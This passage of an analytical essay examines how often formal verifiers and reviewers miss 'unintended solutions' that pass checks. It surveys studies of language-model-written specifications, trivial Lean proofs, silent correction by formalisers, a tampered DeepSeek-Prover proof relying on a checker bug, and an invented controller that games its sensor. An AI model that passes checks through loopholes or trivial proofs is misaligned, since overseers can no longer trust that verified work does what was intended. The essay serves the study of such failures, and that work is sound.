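The Velvet and Lean specifications cover only the first and fourth requirements. In the Velvet version, the number of deleted rows is an input, and the program just clears the identifier and returns that number. A mutant that leaves the identifier in place or changes the number fails verification. But the program contains no deletion, so no mutation can move the clearing before the deletion. A real patch with that mistake would violate the intent without changing the mutation score.

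The problem is worse when a specification leaves out whole functions. If a fix has to change five functions, a specification that covers one perfectly and omits the other four can still reject every mutant, because the formal model has no code from those four for the test to alter. An exercise with only one function can't have this defect, so a benchmark of such exercises can't measure how common it is.

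Ma and colleagues measured it by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 only the problem report and the project's code. Claude had to write a specification and a program that verified against it. Three language-model auditors then judged each specification on five properties, and it passed if a majority accepted all five. On average across the three verification systems, 56 per cent passed. The failure rates for the individual properties were very uneven:

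| Property | Requirement | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The functions covered include all the behaviour that the report requires | 42.5% |
| Soundness | The intended behaviour satisfies the specification | 13.1% |
| Completeness | No faulty version of the covered functions can verify | 3.9% |
| Admissibility | The preconditions exclude no input that the corrected code handles | 3.1% |
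| Axiom soundness | The axioms are true and do not describe the fix itself | 1.9% |

"Faithfulness" here means coverage, which is narrower than a complete match with the intent, but the auditors seem to have applied it more broadly. In four repeated runs with Nagini, all 126 specifications that failed completeness also failed faithfulness. But 559 of the 1,997 specifications in those runs, or 28 per cent, failed only on faithfulness.

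The Django example fits the contrast between completeness and faithfulness. Checking Claude's specifications for wrong versions of the covered functions would find few problems, but checking them for missing behaviour would find many. The verifier did not flag the missing behaviour either, since Claude's program satisfied its own specification in at least 499 of the 500 cases in each Nagini run.

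The results also varied between runs. Claude's specification passed in all four runs for 24 per cent of the problems, failed in all four for 28 per cent, and passed in only some for the remaining 49 per cent. A reviewer who had approved one specification from the model would therefore have had little reason to trust another.

The 44 per cent of specifications that failed the audit in the main experiment is not an estimate of how many programs were wrong, because a program may still be good even if its specification has a loophole or another defect. In another experiment, Claude wrote a specification, a verified program and a patch for the real project. The audit failed 50.5 per cent of specifications whose patches passed the hidden tests and 92.3 per cent of those whose patches failed them.

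A better estimate comes from a variant in which Claude also knew which functions and files to change. In each of the three systems, all 500 programs passed verification against Claude's own specifications, but between 38 and 51 of the patches failed the hidden tests. If those patches matched their verified programs, about 8 to 10 per cent of the solutions were unintended. Ma and colleagues did not check this for the failed patches. They compared patch and program only when the patch had passed the tests, and in those cases the two nearly always agreed. The estimate also leaves out any wrong patch that passed the tests.

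### Comparisons across task sizes

Side by side, the three studies suggest that specifications get much worse as tasks approach real work:

| Study | What the model received | Who or what judged the result | Specifications judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faria and colleagues | Finished code, description and tests | The researchers, by hand | 96.4% |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | Competition problem and examples | Official tests and hacks | 51.1–77.8%, frontier models |
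| Ma and colleagues | Problem report and project code | A panel of language models | 56% |

Besides differing in task size, the studies used different models, gave them different information and applied different criteria. A specification that passed one study's criteria might have failed another's. The table therefore cannot show how much of the fall from 96 to 56 per cent is due to size.

Comparisons within the study by Ma and colleagues avoid much of this problem, because the model, its instructions and the audit procedure stayed the same. Most of the 500 fixes were small, with a median of seven changed lines, but some were larger. Ma and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change an average of 146 lines against 14 in the first set. The following results are for Nagini:

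| Group of problems | Number | Specifications passing the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fix changes one file | 429 | 52.5% |
| Fix changes several files | 71 | 32.0% |
| Estimated time to fix under 15 minutes | 194 | 59.0% |
| Estimated time 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 45.5% |
| Estimated time 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 34.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 242 | 31.0% |

The pass rate is lower for larger problems by every measure in the table. When Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of properties they had tested, only the estimated time to fix remained clearly associated with the result, so the 20-point difference between one file and several files is less certain than it appears. The other systems also did worse on SWE-bench Pro, where Velvet fell from 60.0 to 35.5 per cent and Lean from 61.4 to 49.2 per cent.

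SWE-bench Pro differs from the first set in more than size. Its problems come from three other projects, and its problem reports are about as long as those in the first set, although the fixes are ten times larger. Some reports may have left out things the developers wanted. Real requests often do too, so the decline is still relevant to premise 4, but more detailed reports might prevent part of it.

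Ma and colleagues also tested how much a good specification helps on each set. They gave Claude one of their admitted specifications and asked for a program that satisfied it and a patch that did the same thing as the program. On the first 500 problems, 94 to 95 per cent of the submissions met both conditions and passed the hidden tests. On SWE-bench Pro, only 55 to 59 per cent did. The pass rate was almost the same when only the hidden tests counted, so failures on those tests explain nearly all of the shortfall.

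Claude scored 61.2 per cent on SWE-bench Pro without a specification, and supplying one did not raise the score. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification drew Claude's attention to the central part of the change and away from the rest. If so, a specification that has passed every check may still cover too little of a large task to ensure a working solution.

Hidden tests can also catch unintended solutions, and Ma and colleagues examined how much those tests missed. They took patches that Claude wrote without a specification or verifier and that passed the hidden tests. An auditor looked for an input that each patch handled incorrectly. A finding counted only if a new test of that input failed on Claude's patch and passed on the developers' fix.

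For the first 500 problems, the share with an acceptable patch fell from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues write that the audit overturned 26.8 per cent of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the difference in percentage points. As a share of the passing patches, it is 134 of 425, or about 32 per cent. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| | First set | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
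| All patches | 500 | 242 |
| Failed the hidden tests | 75 | 94 |
| Passed the tests but failed the audit | 134 | 106 |
| Passed both | 291 | 42 |
| Share of passing patches overturned | 32% | 72% |
| Apparent catch rate of the hidden tests | 36% | 47% |

On the larger tasks, the audit overturned more than twice the share of passing patches, but the tests' apparent catch rate did not fall. If every patch that failed the tests or the audit was faulty, the tests caught 75 of 209 faulty patches in the first set and 94 of 200 in SWE-bench Pro. The audit overturned more of the passing patches mainly because a larger share of Claude's patches were faulty, 83 per cent in SWE-bench Pro compared with 42 per cent in the first set. This is a reason to doubt premise 4 even if reviewers catch errors equally well at any task size.

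These patches had no formal proof, so they are not unintended formal solutions. No one ran the same audit on submissions that a verifier had accepted, so a direct comparison isn't possible. A patch can also differ from the developers' fix where the problem report does not specify the right behaviour. The audit of the first set is less well documented than the other results, and an appendix still describes it as not yet run.

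### Tasks and specifications that dropped out

Of the 266 Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, 22 have no admitted specification in any of the three verification systems. Their specifications describe the values that a program computes, and the hidden tests for these problems turn on something else. In 16 cases, the fix renamed or moved code. The other six changed how a function is called, how it stores data internally, or effects outside the program's computed values. (Two more problems failed in only some of the systems.)

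Leaving out a renamed function probably has little effect on the measured rates, but it limits the results to tasks whose purpose appears in computed values. A user may care about effects on files or running processes, and a specification that describes only values would not catch errors in those effects.

The audits of the admitted specifications are weak evidence of how often such specifications go wrong. The auditor that compared specifications with problem reports cleared all 3,002 versions it examined. Ma and colleagues explain that a near-zero rate follows from how they built the specifications, since they revised each one until the attacks on it failed. The result therefore reflects survivorship bias, even if the process did make the specifications good.

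The process appears to have missed a few errors. Two of the verification systems at first admitted a specification for one of the 22 problems. Ma and colleagues later withdrew both specifications because they described a change in values that the real code never produces. The two incomplete Django specifications also passed every check, because a specification could leave out part of the behaviour as long as the old code failed it. Of the 500 specifications that Claude received in one experiment, 449 have since changed. Ma and colleagues do not give the reasons, so the changes may not all be corrections.

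Nobody had revised the specifications behind the 56 per cent figure to satisfy the auditors, so how the specifications were constructed does not explain the result. The figure's weakness is instead that all the auditors were language models. Ma and colleagues do not compare the auditors' verdicts with human ones, so the true share could be higher or lower.

For a panel like the one behind the 56 per cent, the auditors' reported agreement on faithfulness was a kappa of 0.772, out of a maximum of 1. The three auditors disagreed about the overall verdict on 18 per cent of the specifications. A stronger model's later audit of other specifications had a kappa of 0.861 on faithfulness. Both values show fairly consistent judgement, but three copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

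The link with the hidden tests is better evidence, because the auditors saw neither the patch nor its test results. Patches failed the tests 22.3 per cent of the time when the specification had failed the stronger model's audit, and 2.1 per cent when it had passed. The odds of failure were 13.5 times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 23. Hard problems may explain part of this, since they could lead to both poor specifications and poor patches. Still, so strong a link would be surprising if the auditors' objections were mostly arbitrary.

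Sometimes the intent is unclear. One report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn proposed limiting certain thresholds to at most 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden test requires that value. A specification would therefore have to contradict the report to pass the test. Ma and colleagues recorded conflicts of this general kind for 17 of the 500 problems in Nagini, 37 in Velvet and 11 in Lean.

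### If reviewers read only the specification

A defender of premise 4 can reply that the solution's size does not matter, because reviewers who trust the verifier need to read only the specification, which can be as short as the two clauses for sorting.

SWE-bench Pro gives this reply some support. Its fixes are about ten times larger than those in the first set, but the Nagini specifications for them cover slightly fewer functions, 1.22 on average against 1.41. Much of a large fix is routine updates in many places, and only a small part changes the behaviour that the tests check. The verifier also took about the same time on both sets.

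But these specifications are long compared with the fixes. In the first set, a Nagini file contains about 29 lines of specification on average, while the developers' fix adds about 10. For a single fix, a reviewer would have more to read than without formal verification, and in a less familiar language, so verification loses the advantage that makes sorting such an attractive example. This comparison is somewhat unfair to verification, because a specification of a whole component would remain useful for many later changes.

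A specification that stays short while the task grows may also omit more. The number of covered functions hardly changed on SWE-bench Pro, but fewer of Claude's specifications passed the audit. Ma and colleagues found that when they constructed their own specifications for the larger fixes, identifying the behaviour that mattered was harder than formalising it. Reviewers have the same difficulty, because they can find a misplaced condition by reading 30 lines carefully, but to notice a missing function they have to know what the whole change should do.

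To rely on the proof, a reviewer also needs to know that the axioms are true and that the formal model matches the real code. For each Nagini specification, Ma and colleagues supply two documents, each typically about 100 lines long. One compares the verified program with the fix step by step, and the other explains what each part of the model represents. Such assumptions have caused problems before. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in the code around the verified programs, not in the specifications.

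The number of axioms is an unreliable measure of the risk. For the same 500 problems, the Nagini versions use 264 axioms, the Velvet versions 80 and the Lean versions 3. Part of the difference reflects a real advantage of Lean, which can define functions that Nagini can only make assumptions about. But the Velvet versions often avoid an axiom by treating another function's result as an input, as with the number of deleted rows in Django. The Nagini version of that specification uses an axiom about the deletion to guarantee that the program deletes the right row before clearing the identifier. The Velvet version is shorter and needs no such axiom, but it doesn't guarantee that the program deletes the right row or that the deletion happens first.

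## Ways to estimate how many unintended solutions are missed

Nobody can count the unintended solutions that passed every check, but several methods can estimate or bound their number. Three biases make this difficult: published collections record only the cases somebody found, reviewers mislabel some cases, and most studies use small tasks. Each method reduces one or two of these biases but relies on its own assumptions.

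### Random audits

The simplest method is to draw a random sample of the solutions that passed every check and examine them much more carefully than before. If N solutions passed and x of the n in the sample turn out to be unintended, the estimated number missed is N × x / n. Suppose reviewers caught 30 unintended solutions and passed 922 others. If an audit of 300 of the 922 finds 3 unintended ones, the reviewers missed an estimated 9 and caught about 30 out of 39, or 77 per cent.

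Random sampling removes the bias from selective recording because it is as likely to pick an unremarkable solution as a bizarre one. The auditors can still overlook errors, and the result applies only to the collection they sampled. Finding rare unintended solutions also requires a large sample. If 10 of the 922 solutions were unintended, a sample of 100 would contain none about 32 per cent of the time.

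Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a small audit of this kind in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. For each of 378 competition-style mathematics problems, one language model wrote 32 solutions and a second translated the most common final answers into Lean statements. Proving a statement was meant to certify its answer. Lean proved at least one answer for 28 per cent of the problems.

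An automatic check sorted the 314 proved statements into types, and one annotator examined 45 examples by hand:

| Type of statement | Share of proved statements | Result of the manual audit |
|---|---|---|
| True arithmetic identity | 40.1% | 6 of 6 faithful |
| Other true claim, for example that a certain number exists | 33.4% | 0 of 6 faithful |
| Trivial identity, X = X | 22.9% | Not faithful |
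| Flagged as false by the automatic check | 2.5% | The check was wrong, not the statement |

The automatic check alone suggested that 74 per cent of the statements were both true and non-trivial. The manual results, weighted by the share of each type, imply that only about 43 per cent were faithful, if the last group counts as faithful. For one problem with the answer 129, the Lean statement was that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true whatever the problem asks. For another, the correct answer was 16√3, but the only proved statement was 16 = 16, which appeared to support the wrong answer 16. The prompt had explicitly forbidden such identities.

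Checking only whether the proved answers were correct would have missed most of the irrelevant proofs. When Lean had proved the answers given in at least three quarters of a problem's 32 solutions, the leading proved answer was correct 96 per cent of the time. But choosing the most common answer without any proof was right for 91 per cent of the test problems, so a correct answer is weak evidence that its proof was relevant.

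The 43 per cent estimate is very uncertain. With six examples of each type, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 54 to 100 per cent for the first type and from 0 to 46 per cent for the second. Moving one of those rates to the far end of its interval would change the overall estimate to about 24 or 58 per cent, depending on which rate moved. The 45 examples also seem to include some that Lean had not proved, because Bourigault and colleagues mention failed proof searches among the audited failures. They call the audit diagnostic, and it covers one pair of small models. A more specialised translator raised the share of problems with a proof to 79 per cent, but they report no separate audit of its statements.

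A second annotator and a larger sample would make such an audit more precise but would not remove errors that all the annotators share, so a label that doesn't depend on human judgement is valuable.

### Certificates of specification strength

For one kind of defect, a proof can replace the reviewer's label. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it permits more than one output for some input. If Q(x, y) means that output y satisfies the postcondition for input x, the set of permitted outputs is

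A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

A specification is strong if |A(x)| = 1 for every x that satisfies the precondition, and weak if |A(x)| > 1 for at least one such x.

Their tool shows that a specification is weak by producing a second program that Dafny verifies against the same specification, and an input on which the two programs give different results. Anyone can run both programs to confirm the difference. The empty-list specification is weak because it permits both [5] and the empty list as outputs for the input [5]. In one of their own examples, a program had to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap exceeded a given distance, but the postcondition required only a result of zero or more. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program returned 462, while a program that always returned 0 also passed verification.

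To certify that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short program that calls the original one twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the called program's specification, so a successful proof shows that the specification allows at most one output for each input. A separate validator checks that the certificate leaves the original program unchanged and adds no assumptions.

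Zeng and colleagues had used a similar idea in *VeriEquivBench*. Their equivalence score requires two proofs: that the code satisfies the specification, and that any output satisfying the specification equals what the code returns. Take a program for the larger of two numbers, a and b, whose postcondition says only that the result is at least a. For a = 3 and b = 5, the specification permits 4, but the code returns 5, so the second proof fails. The reference solutions in three earlier benchmarks passed both proofs at these rates:

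| Benchmark | Share with an equivalence score |
|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | 76.2% |
| CloverBench | 61.3% |
| DafnyBench | 43.1% |

The remaining specifications are not all weak, because Dafny can fail to prove a true claim. When Silva and colleagues ran the older check on 587 specifications that they had certified as strong, it proved 453 of them (77 per cent) strong. One of those it failed to prove was for a program that squares each element of an array. The specification fully determines the output, but the check had lost a technical fact about memory that Dafny needed for the proof.

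Their own tool produced certificates for 3,570 of 3,910 short programs, using less than a minute of computing time per program on average. They completed the other 340 certificates separately and checked them with the same validator. In total, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. Most of the programs come from *VeriEquivBench*, which deliberately includes incomplete specifications, so this proportion is not typical.

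The 218 programs from Dafny-Synthesis are more informative, because human annotators had already labelled each specification. The published totals give these counts:

| | Labelled weak | Labelled strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified weak | 32 | 19 | 51 |
| Certified strong | 1 | 166 | 167 |

The annotators therefore recognised 32 of the 51 weak specifications, a catch rate of 63 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 49 to 75 per cent). This is one of the few human catch rates measured against a reference that did not come from reviewers or language models.

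The count probably understates how well the annotators did their task, which was to judge whether a specification captured the intent. Some tasks have several right answers. For example, a request to return any position of a value in a list permits more than one output, so a faithful specification for it is weak by this definition. Some of the 19 labels could therefore be correct. The count also concerns loopholes, and the original programs may all do what their authors wanted even where loopholes exist.

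A strong specification can also state the wrong intent. For a program that should add up a list, the postcondition "the result is 0" is strong because it permits exactly one output. This happened with the one specification that the annotators had labelled weak and the tool certified as strong. Silva and colleagues found that it determined a unique behaviour, but not the one in the task description, so the annotators were right about the intent.

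Zeng and colleagues saw the same problem when models wrote both code and specification. GPT-5 produced an equivalent pair for only 2.65 per cent of a set of new algorithmic problems, and in many of those pairs the code and specification agreed because both simplified the task in the same way. To detect this, the researchers had one model translate the specification back into ordinary language and another compare the translation with the request, which again relies on a fallible judge.

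Certificates remove label errors about whether a specification allows different outputs, and running the tool on a whole collection avoids selective recording. However, certificates do not establish intent, and they cover a limited range of tasks. Silva and colleagues excluded 2,880 programs, mostly because Dafny could not verify them, and expect industrial code to be harder.

### Lower bounds from altered inputs

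Another way to avoid reference labels is to give a system inputs known to be true or false and check whether its formal outputs have the same truth values. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) did this in *FaithformBench* for formalisers, models that translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean. They took 12,784 single steps from solutions that human experts had judged free of errors and used GPT-5.2 to write a false but plausible version of each. A formaliser translated both versions, and an AI prover tried to prove or refute each translation.

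A faithful translation must be true if the original step is valid and false if it is invalid. So a translation is unfaithful if the prover refutes it when the step is valid, or proves it when the step is invalid. The researchers call the second case silent correction. Neither case requires anyone to write a correct translation for comparison.

Let R be the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refutes, P the share of altered steps whose translation it proves, and E the share of all inputs for which the formaliser produces no usable Lean statement. The lower bound on the share of unfaithful outputs is

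R/2 + P/2 + E.

The first two shares each concern half of the inputs, so they are divided by two. With invented values of R = 4 per cent, P = 20 per cent and E = 5 per cent, at least 17 per cent of the outputs would be unfaithful. A weaker prover would find fewer contradictions, which could lower the bound but not make it too high. Only P is directly relevant to unintended solutions, because in the other two cases there is no proof of the translated statement for a verifier to accept.

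One altered step shows how a silent correction can arise. In the original step, if 3ˣ = 5 for a real number x, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45. The altered step replaced 45 with 51. The formaliser Kimina then declared x to be a natural number, although it had used a real number for the original step. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion follows trivially. In another case, Qwen Plus translated a false equation between two fractions using division of natural numbers, which made both sides 0. The same kind of division had caused the problem with Tao's lemma about prime numbers.

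The bound depends on the altered steps really being false. Three language models judged 97.8 per cent of the alterations effective. Human annotators checked 219 examples and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9 per cent of them. In most of the disagreements, the model had been stricter. Even if the other 2.2 per cent of altered steps were all still true and all counted as silent corrections, the bound would be only 1.1 percentage points too high. (GPT-5.2 also served as one of the three judges of its own alterations, so the human check matters.)

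Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised formalisers and four general-purpose models. All the specialised formalisers often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Its developers had trained it to produce provable statements, and this training may reward repairing a false claim. The general-purpose models silently corrected errors less often, perhaps partly because they were prompted not to correct mistakes.

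The method cannot detect when a valid step is translated into a true statement that has little to do with it. A system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The method also misses any translation that is weaker than the original but still true, as many of the oversimplified statements in miniF2F were. A low bound is therefore weak evidence that the translations are faithful.

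The bound also does not give a rate for ordinary use, because half of the test inputs are false by design. False claims are rare when people formalise published theorems, but may be common when they use Lean to check a model's reasoning. The method avoids selective recording and needs no reference translations, but its tasks are single steps of school and competition mathematics.

### Seeded defects

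Researchers can also plant known errors in the material that a reviewer or automatic check examines. The share of planted errors found estimates the catch rate. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80 per cent, and also find 24 real ones, there should be 24 / 0.8 = 30 real errors in total, of which the reviewers missed 6.

This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the reviewers recognise only 40 per cent of the real errors, the 24 they found come from a total of 60, and they missed 36. They would still have found 40 of the 50 planted errors, so that result can't show whether real errors are harder to find.

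Seeding, or planting errors deliberately, largely avoids wrong labels and sets the total number of errors in advance. But people can plant only the errors they think of, and their ideas come largely from cases that somebody has already caught. The choice of seeds can therefore reintroduce the bias from selective recording.

Mutation testing automates seeding, and the certificates of Silva and colleagues can be used to see what it misses. Their tool could at first make 40 kinds of change to Dafny code. If a changed version still passes verification but behaves differently, the specification is weak. For some of the Dafny-Synthesis programs, no changed version had passed. Two of the researchers read these programs, worked out which behaviour the specification left open, and added nine kinds of change, such as swapping the first two elements of a list. Without these additions, the tool would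 have missed 8 of 50 weak specifications on Dafny-Synthesis and 10 of 404 on a separate sample.

Even the extended set missed some weaknesses. The tool used the mutation score as a fallback for 324 specifications that it could not certify automatically. Of these, 32 rejected every changed program, which would normally be a sign of strength, but later certificates showed that 21 of them were weak. These specifications were left over from an otherwise successful search, so the proportion does not apply to specifications in general. Still, a specification can have a perfect mutation score and a real loophole, as the SWE-PROOF specifications that omitted whole parts of a fix also showed.

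Unintentional human mistakes are more realistic seeds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 903 wrong C programs that competitors had submitted to programming contests. They gave a language model each program with the original problem description, without saying that the program was wrong, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail. Some wrong programs still passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the mistake or because the model had copied the mistake into it. More elaborate prompts did not fully prevent this.

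Verification in such a test can also fail because a helpful annotation is missing or the specification itself is wrong, so a failure does not always mean that an incorrect program was caught. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the specifications on test cases to separate these reasons. The programs they used as seeds are also a selected sample, because the contest's tests had caught all of them. Programs with mistakes too subtle for those tests are absent.

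### When a check misses nothing

Sometimes a check catches every error in a test. The result still leaves room for misses, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that the check misses each error with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of n errors is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

The largest m that would still produce a perfect result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

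m ≈ 3/n.

If a checker rejects all n errors planted to test it, 3/n is an approximate upper bound on its miss rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Sun and colleagues planted 240 errors to test Clover, and it rejected them all, so the bound is 3/240, or 1.25 per cent.

But the 240 errors were not independent, because they were four altered versions of each of 60 programs. If Clover tended to catch or miss all four versions of a program together, the effective sample would be closer to 60 and the bound closer to 5 per cent. The bound is also 5 per cent for any single type of alteration, such as weakened annotations.

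Clover's results on errors that nobody had planted support a much weaker conclusion. Among the existing programs that Clover could process, Sun and colleagues judged six to be incorrect, and Clover rejected all six. The approximation is poor with so few cases, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the miss rate. That bound holds only if the researchers' inspection caught every incorrect program that Clover accepted.

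The rule also applies to audits that find no errors. Among the *VeriEquivBench* files that contain a single program, 88 specifications were labelled "weak" although Silva and colleagues had certified them as strong. Two of the researchers compared a random 10 of these with their task descriptions and found that all 10 matched. The exact bound for 10 cases is 26 per cent, so up to about a quarter of the 88 could still fail to match the intended task.

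In every case, the formula accounts only for random sampling error. It cannot correct for wrong labels or unrepresentative planted errors. It also fails if researchers keep revising the material until a check finds nothing, as SWE-PROOF did with its specifications.

### Capture-recapture

Two separate reviews of the same material can provide an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted it to inspections in which several people read the same design or code and list its faults.

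Suppose that reviewer A finds 30 unintended solutions, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60 per cent. If B also found 60 per cent of all the unintended solutions, the 24 on B's list imply a total of 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general, if the reviewers find a and b cases and share s of them, the estimated total is

a × b / s,

which here is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different cases, so an estimated 4 remain unseen.

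Now suppose another 40 unintended solutions exist that neither reviewer could recognise. The reviewers would still find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, so the estimate would still be 40. The true total would be 80, with 44 found by neither reviewer. The method estimates only the number of solutions that the reviewers had some chance of finding.

Cases that are hard but not impossible to detect can also distort the result. In the earlier example of 100 exploits, half of them easy to detect and half hard, two equally good reviewers each find about 50 and share about 41. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41 = 61, and the reviewers have already found 59, so the estimate leaves only 2 undiscovered instead of the actual 41. When reviewers miss the same cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

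Two runs by Silva and colleagues allow a test against a known total, although they did not use the runs for this purpose. Both runs searched the same 491 specifications for evidence of weakness. One used all 49 kinds of change to the code and found 381 weak specifications. The other used 12 selected kinds, which left more time for each, and found 402. The two lists shared 377. Capture-recapture gives

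402 × 381 / 377 ≈ 406,

and the two lists together already contain 406, so the estimate is that nothing remains. In fact 431 of the specifications were weak, as later certificates proved, and both runs had missed 25.

This test is harsh because the runs used overlapping sets of changes and were much more alike than two people need be. A better design would combine methods with different weaknesses, such as a human reader and a prover that looks for counterexamples. But if each method mainly finds a different kind of defect, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. If A and B had shared only 6 cases instead of 18, the estimated total would have been 120. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom raise the same one.

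With three or more reviewers, analysts can use models that allow some cases to be harder to find than others. These models use the overlaps between the reviewers' lists to estimate how many hard cases remain, but analysts still have to assume something about the cases that no reviewer found.

### Comparison of the methods

None of these methods makes results from small tasks representative of large ones. A random audit comes closest to solving this problem, because an organisation can sample its own accepted solutions of any size.

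| Method | Formal-methods example | Main assumption | Biases that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Bourigault and colleagues | Auditors recognise the unintended solutions in the sample | Wrong labels; tasks outside the sampled collection |
| Certificates | Silva and colleagues | The task has one right output for each input | Wrong labels about intent; unrepresentative tasks |
| Altered inputs | Cornish and colleagues | The original steps are valid and the altered ones are not | Unrepresentative tasks; true but irrelevant statements also escape |
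| Seeded defects | Wang and colleagues | Real errors are as easy to catch as the seeds | Selective recording, through the choice of seeds; unrepresentative tasks |
| Zero-miss bound | Sun and colleagues | The test errors are independent and resemble real ones | All three, depending on how researchers chose and labelled the errors |
| Capture-recapture | Two runs by Silva and colleagues | Reviews are independent, and no group of cases is much harder to find | Selective recording of hard cases; wrong labels; unrepresentative tasks |

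## How many misses are too many

How many unintended solutions a check can acceptably miss depends on how often solvers find intended solutions and how much harm each miss does. If solvers rarely find intended solutions, unintended ones can make up a large share of the solutions that pass, even when the check misses few of them. A check that misses many can still be good enough if intended solutions are common and each miss does little harm. Premise 5 of the argument that unintended solutions are a minor nuisance is that the misses do little harm.

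### The same catch rate on harder tasks

Suppose that each attempt at a task gives an intended solution with probability h, an exploit with probability e, and otherwise nothing that the verifier accepts. Reviewers catch a share s of the exploits and discard them. (Here h is a rate, not the cost of an escape as in the earlier product.) The share of unintended solutions among those that pass both the verifier and the reviewers is then

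e(1 − s) / (h + e(1 − s)).

With e = 0.02 and s = 0.95, solvers produce 200 exploits in 10,000 attempts. Reviewers catch 190, and 10 escape. The other results depend on h:

| h | Intended solutions | Escapes | Unintended share of those that pass | Catch rate needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 9% | 99.5% |
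| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 99.95% |

The number of escapes is the same in every row, but the number of good solutions falls. If the solver can never solve a task as intended, h is zero and every solution that passes is unintended.

The same effect appears in the patches that Ma and colleagues audited, although those patches had no formal proofs. The audit overturned a larger share of the passing patches on larger tasks, mainly because Claude had written fewer good patches for those tasks.

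The table assumes that e and s stay constant as tasks get harder, but there are reasons to expect both to change. Harder tasks often need longer specifications, which have more room for loopholes, and a solver that can't find the intended solution may keep searching until it finds an unintended one. But an exploit may also need a difficult proof, and reviewers who catch an exploit will normally repair the specification, which lowers e for later attempts.

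Reviewers may miss more in a long solution, but on hard tasks they have fewer solutions to read. The verifier accepts only 210 of the 10,000 attempts in the last row of the table, compared with 3,200 in the first, so reviewers could spend 15 times as long on each. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* already do something similar with claimed proofs of the open conjectures in their repository.

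The formula also leaves out false alarms. If reviewers wrongly discard a share f of the intended solutions, h becomes h(1 − f). An f of 0.05 barely changes the first row, but reviewers who become much more suspicious on hard tasks could discard many of the few intended solutions.

### What an escape costs

Let b be the value of an intended solution and k the cost of an escape. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing, it pays to use the solutions that pass if hb is greater than e(1 − s)k, or

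k / b < h / (e(1 − s)).

In the first row of the table, the right-hand side is 300, so the user is better off using the solutions even if an escape does nearly 300 times as much damage as a good solution does good. In the last row it is 1, so this holds only if an escape does less damage than a good solution does good.

The cost k depends largely on who would notice an escape, how soon, and whether they could undo its effects:

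| Where the solution is used | Who would notice | When | What they could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Researchers who read the proofs or re-audit the tasks | Within days or after years | The score, but not decisions already based on it |
| Lemma in a shared library | Somebody whose own proof needs the lemma | At the first use that depends on the faulty part | The lemma and the proofs built on it |
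| Deployed controller | Operators, or people it harms | When a situation arises that the specification overlooked | The software, but not physical damage |

Niels Voss gives an example of the benchmark case in his reply to Rute (2025) in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. In spring 2025 a reader, Wang Jingting, noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were false and relied on the `apply?` bug. Although this was tampering rather than a faulty specification, the consequences for a score are similar. Researchers could discard the proofs and recalculate the score. Voss thinks the incident also prompted work on a better checker.

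A lemma in a library has the protection Tao described, because later proofs test it. Definitions get a similar test. Joseph Myers writes in the same discussion that before a definition enters Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, it may need more supporting results to show that it is correct. But a library can hold a faulty lemma for years if nobody uses the part that is wrong.

Often no later proof depends on a controller, which is a program that steers a physical system. Suppose, as an invented example, that a specification requires the temperature at a sensor to stay below 15 degrees, and the controller satisfies it by blowing cold air straight at the sensor. The rest of the room would overheat while every reading looked normal, and operators would find out when equipment failed.

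Switching a controller off can also be dangerous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use, and recommends a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In security software, the first person to notice a loophole may be an attacker, who has good reason not to report it.

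### Guaranteed safe AI

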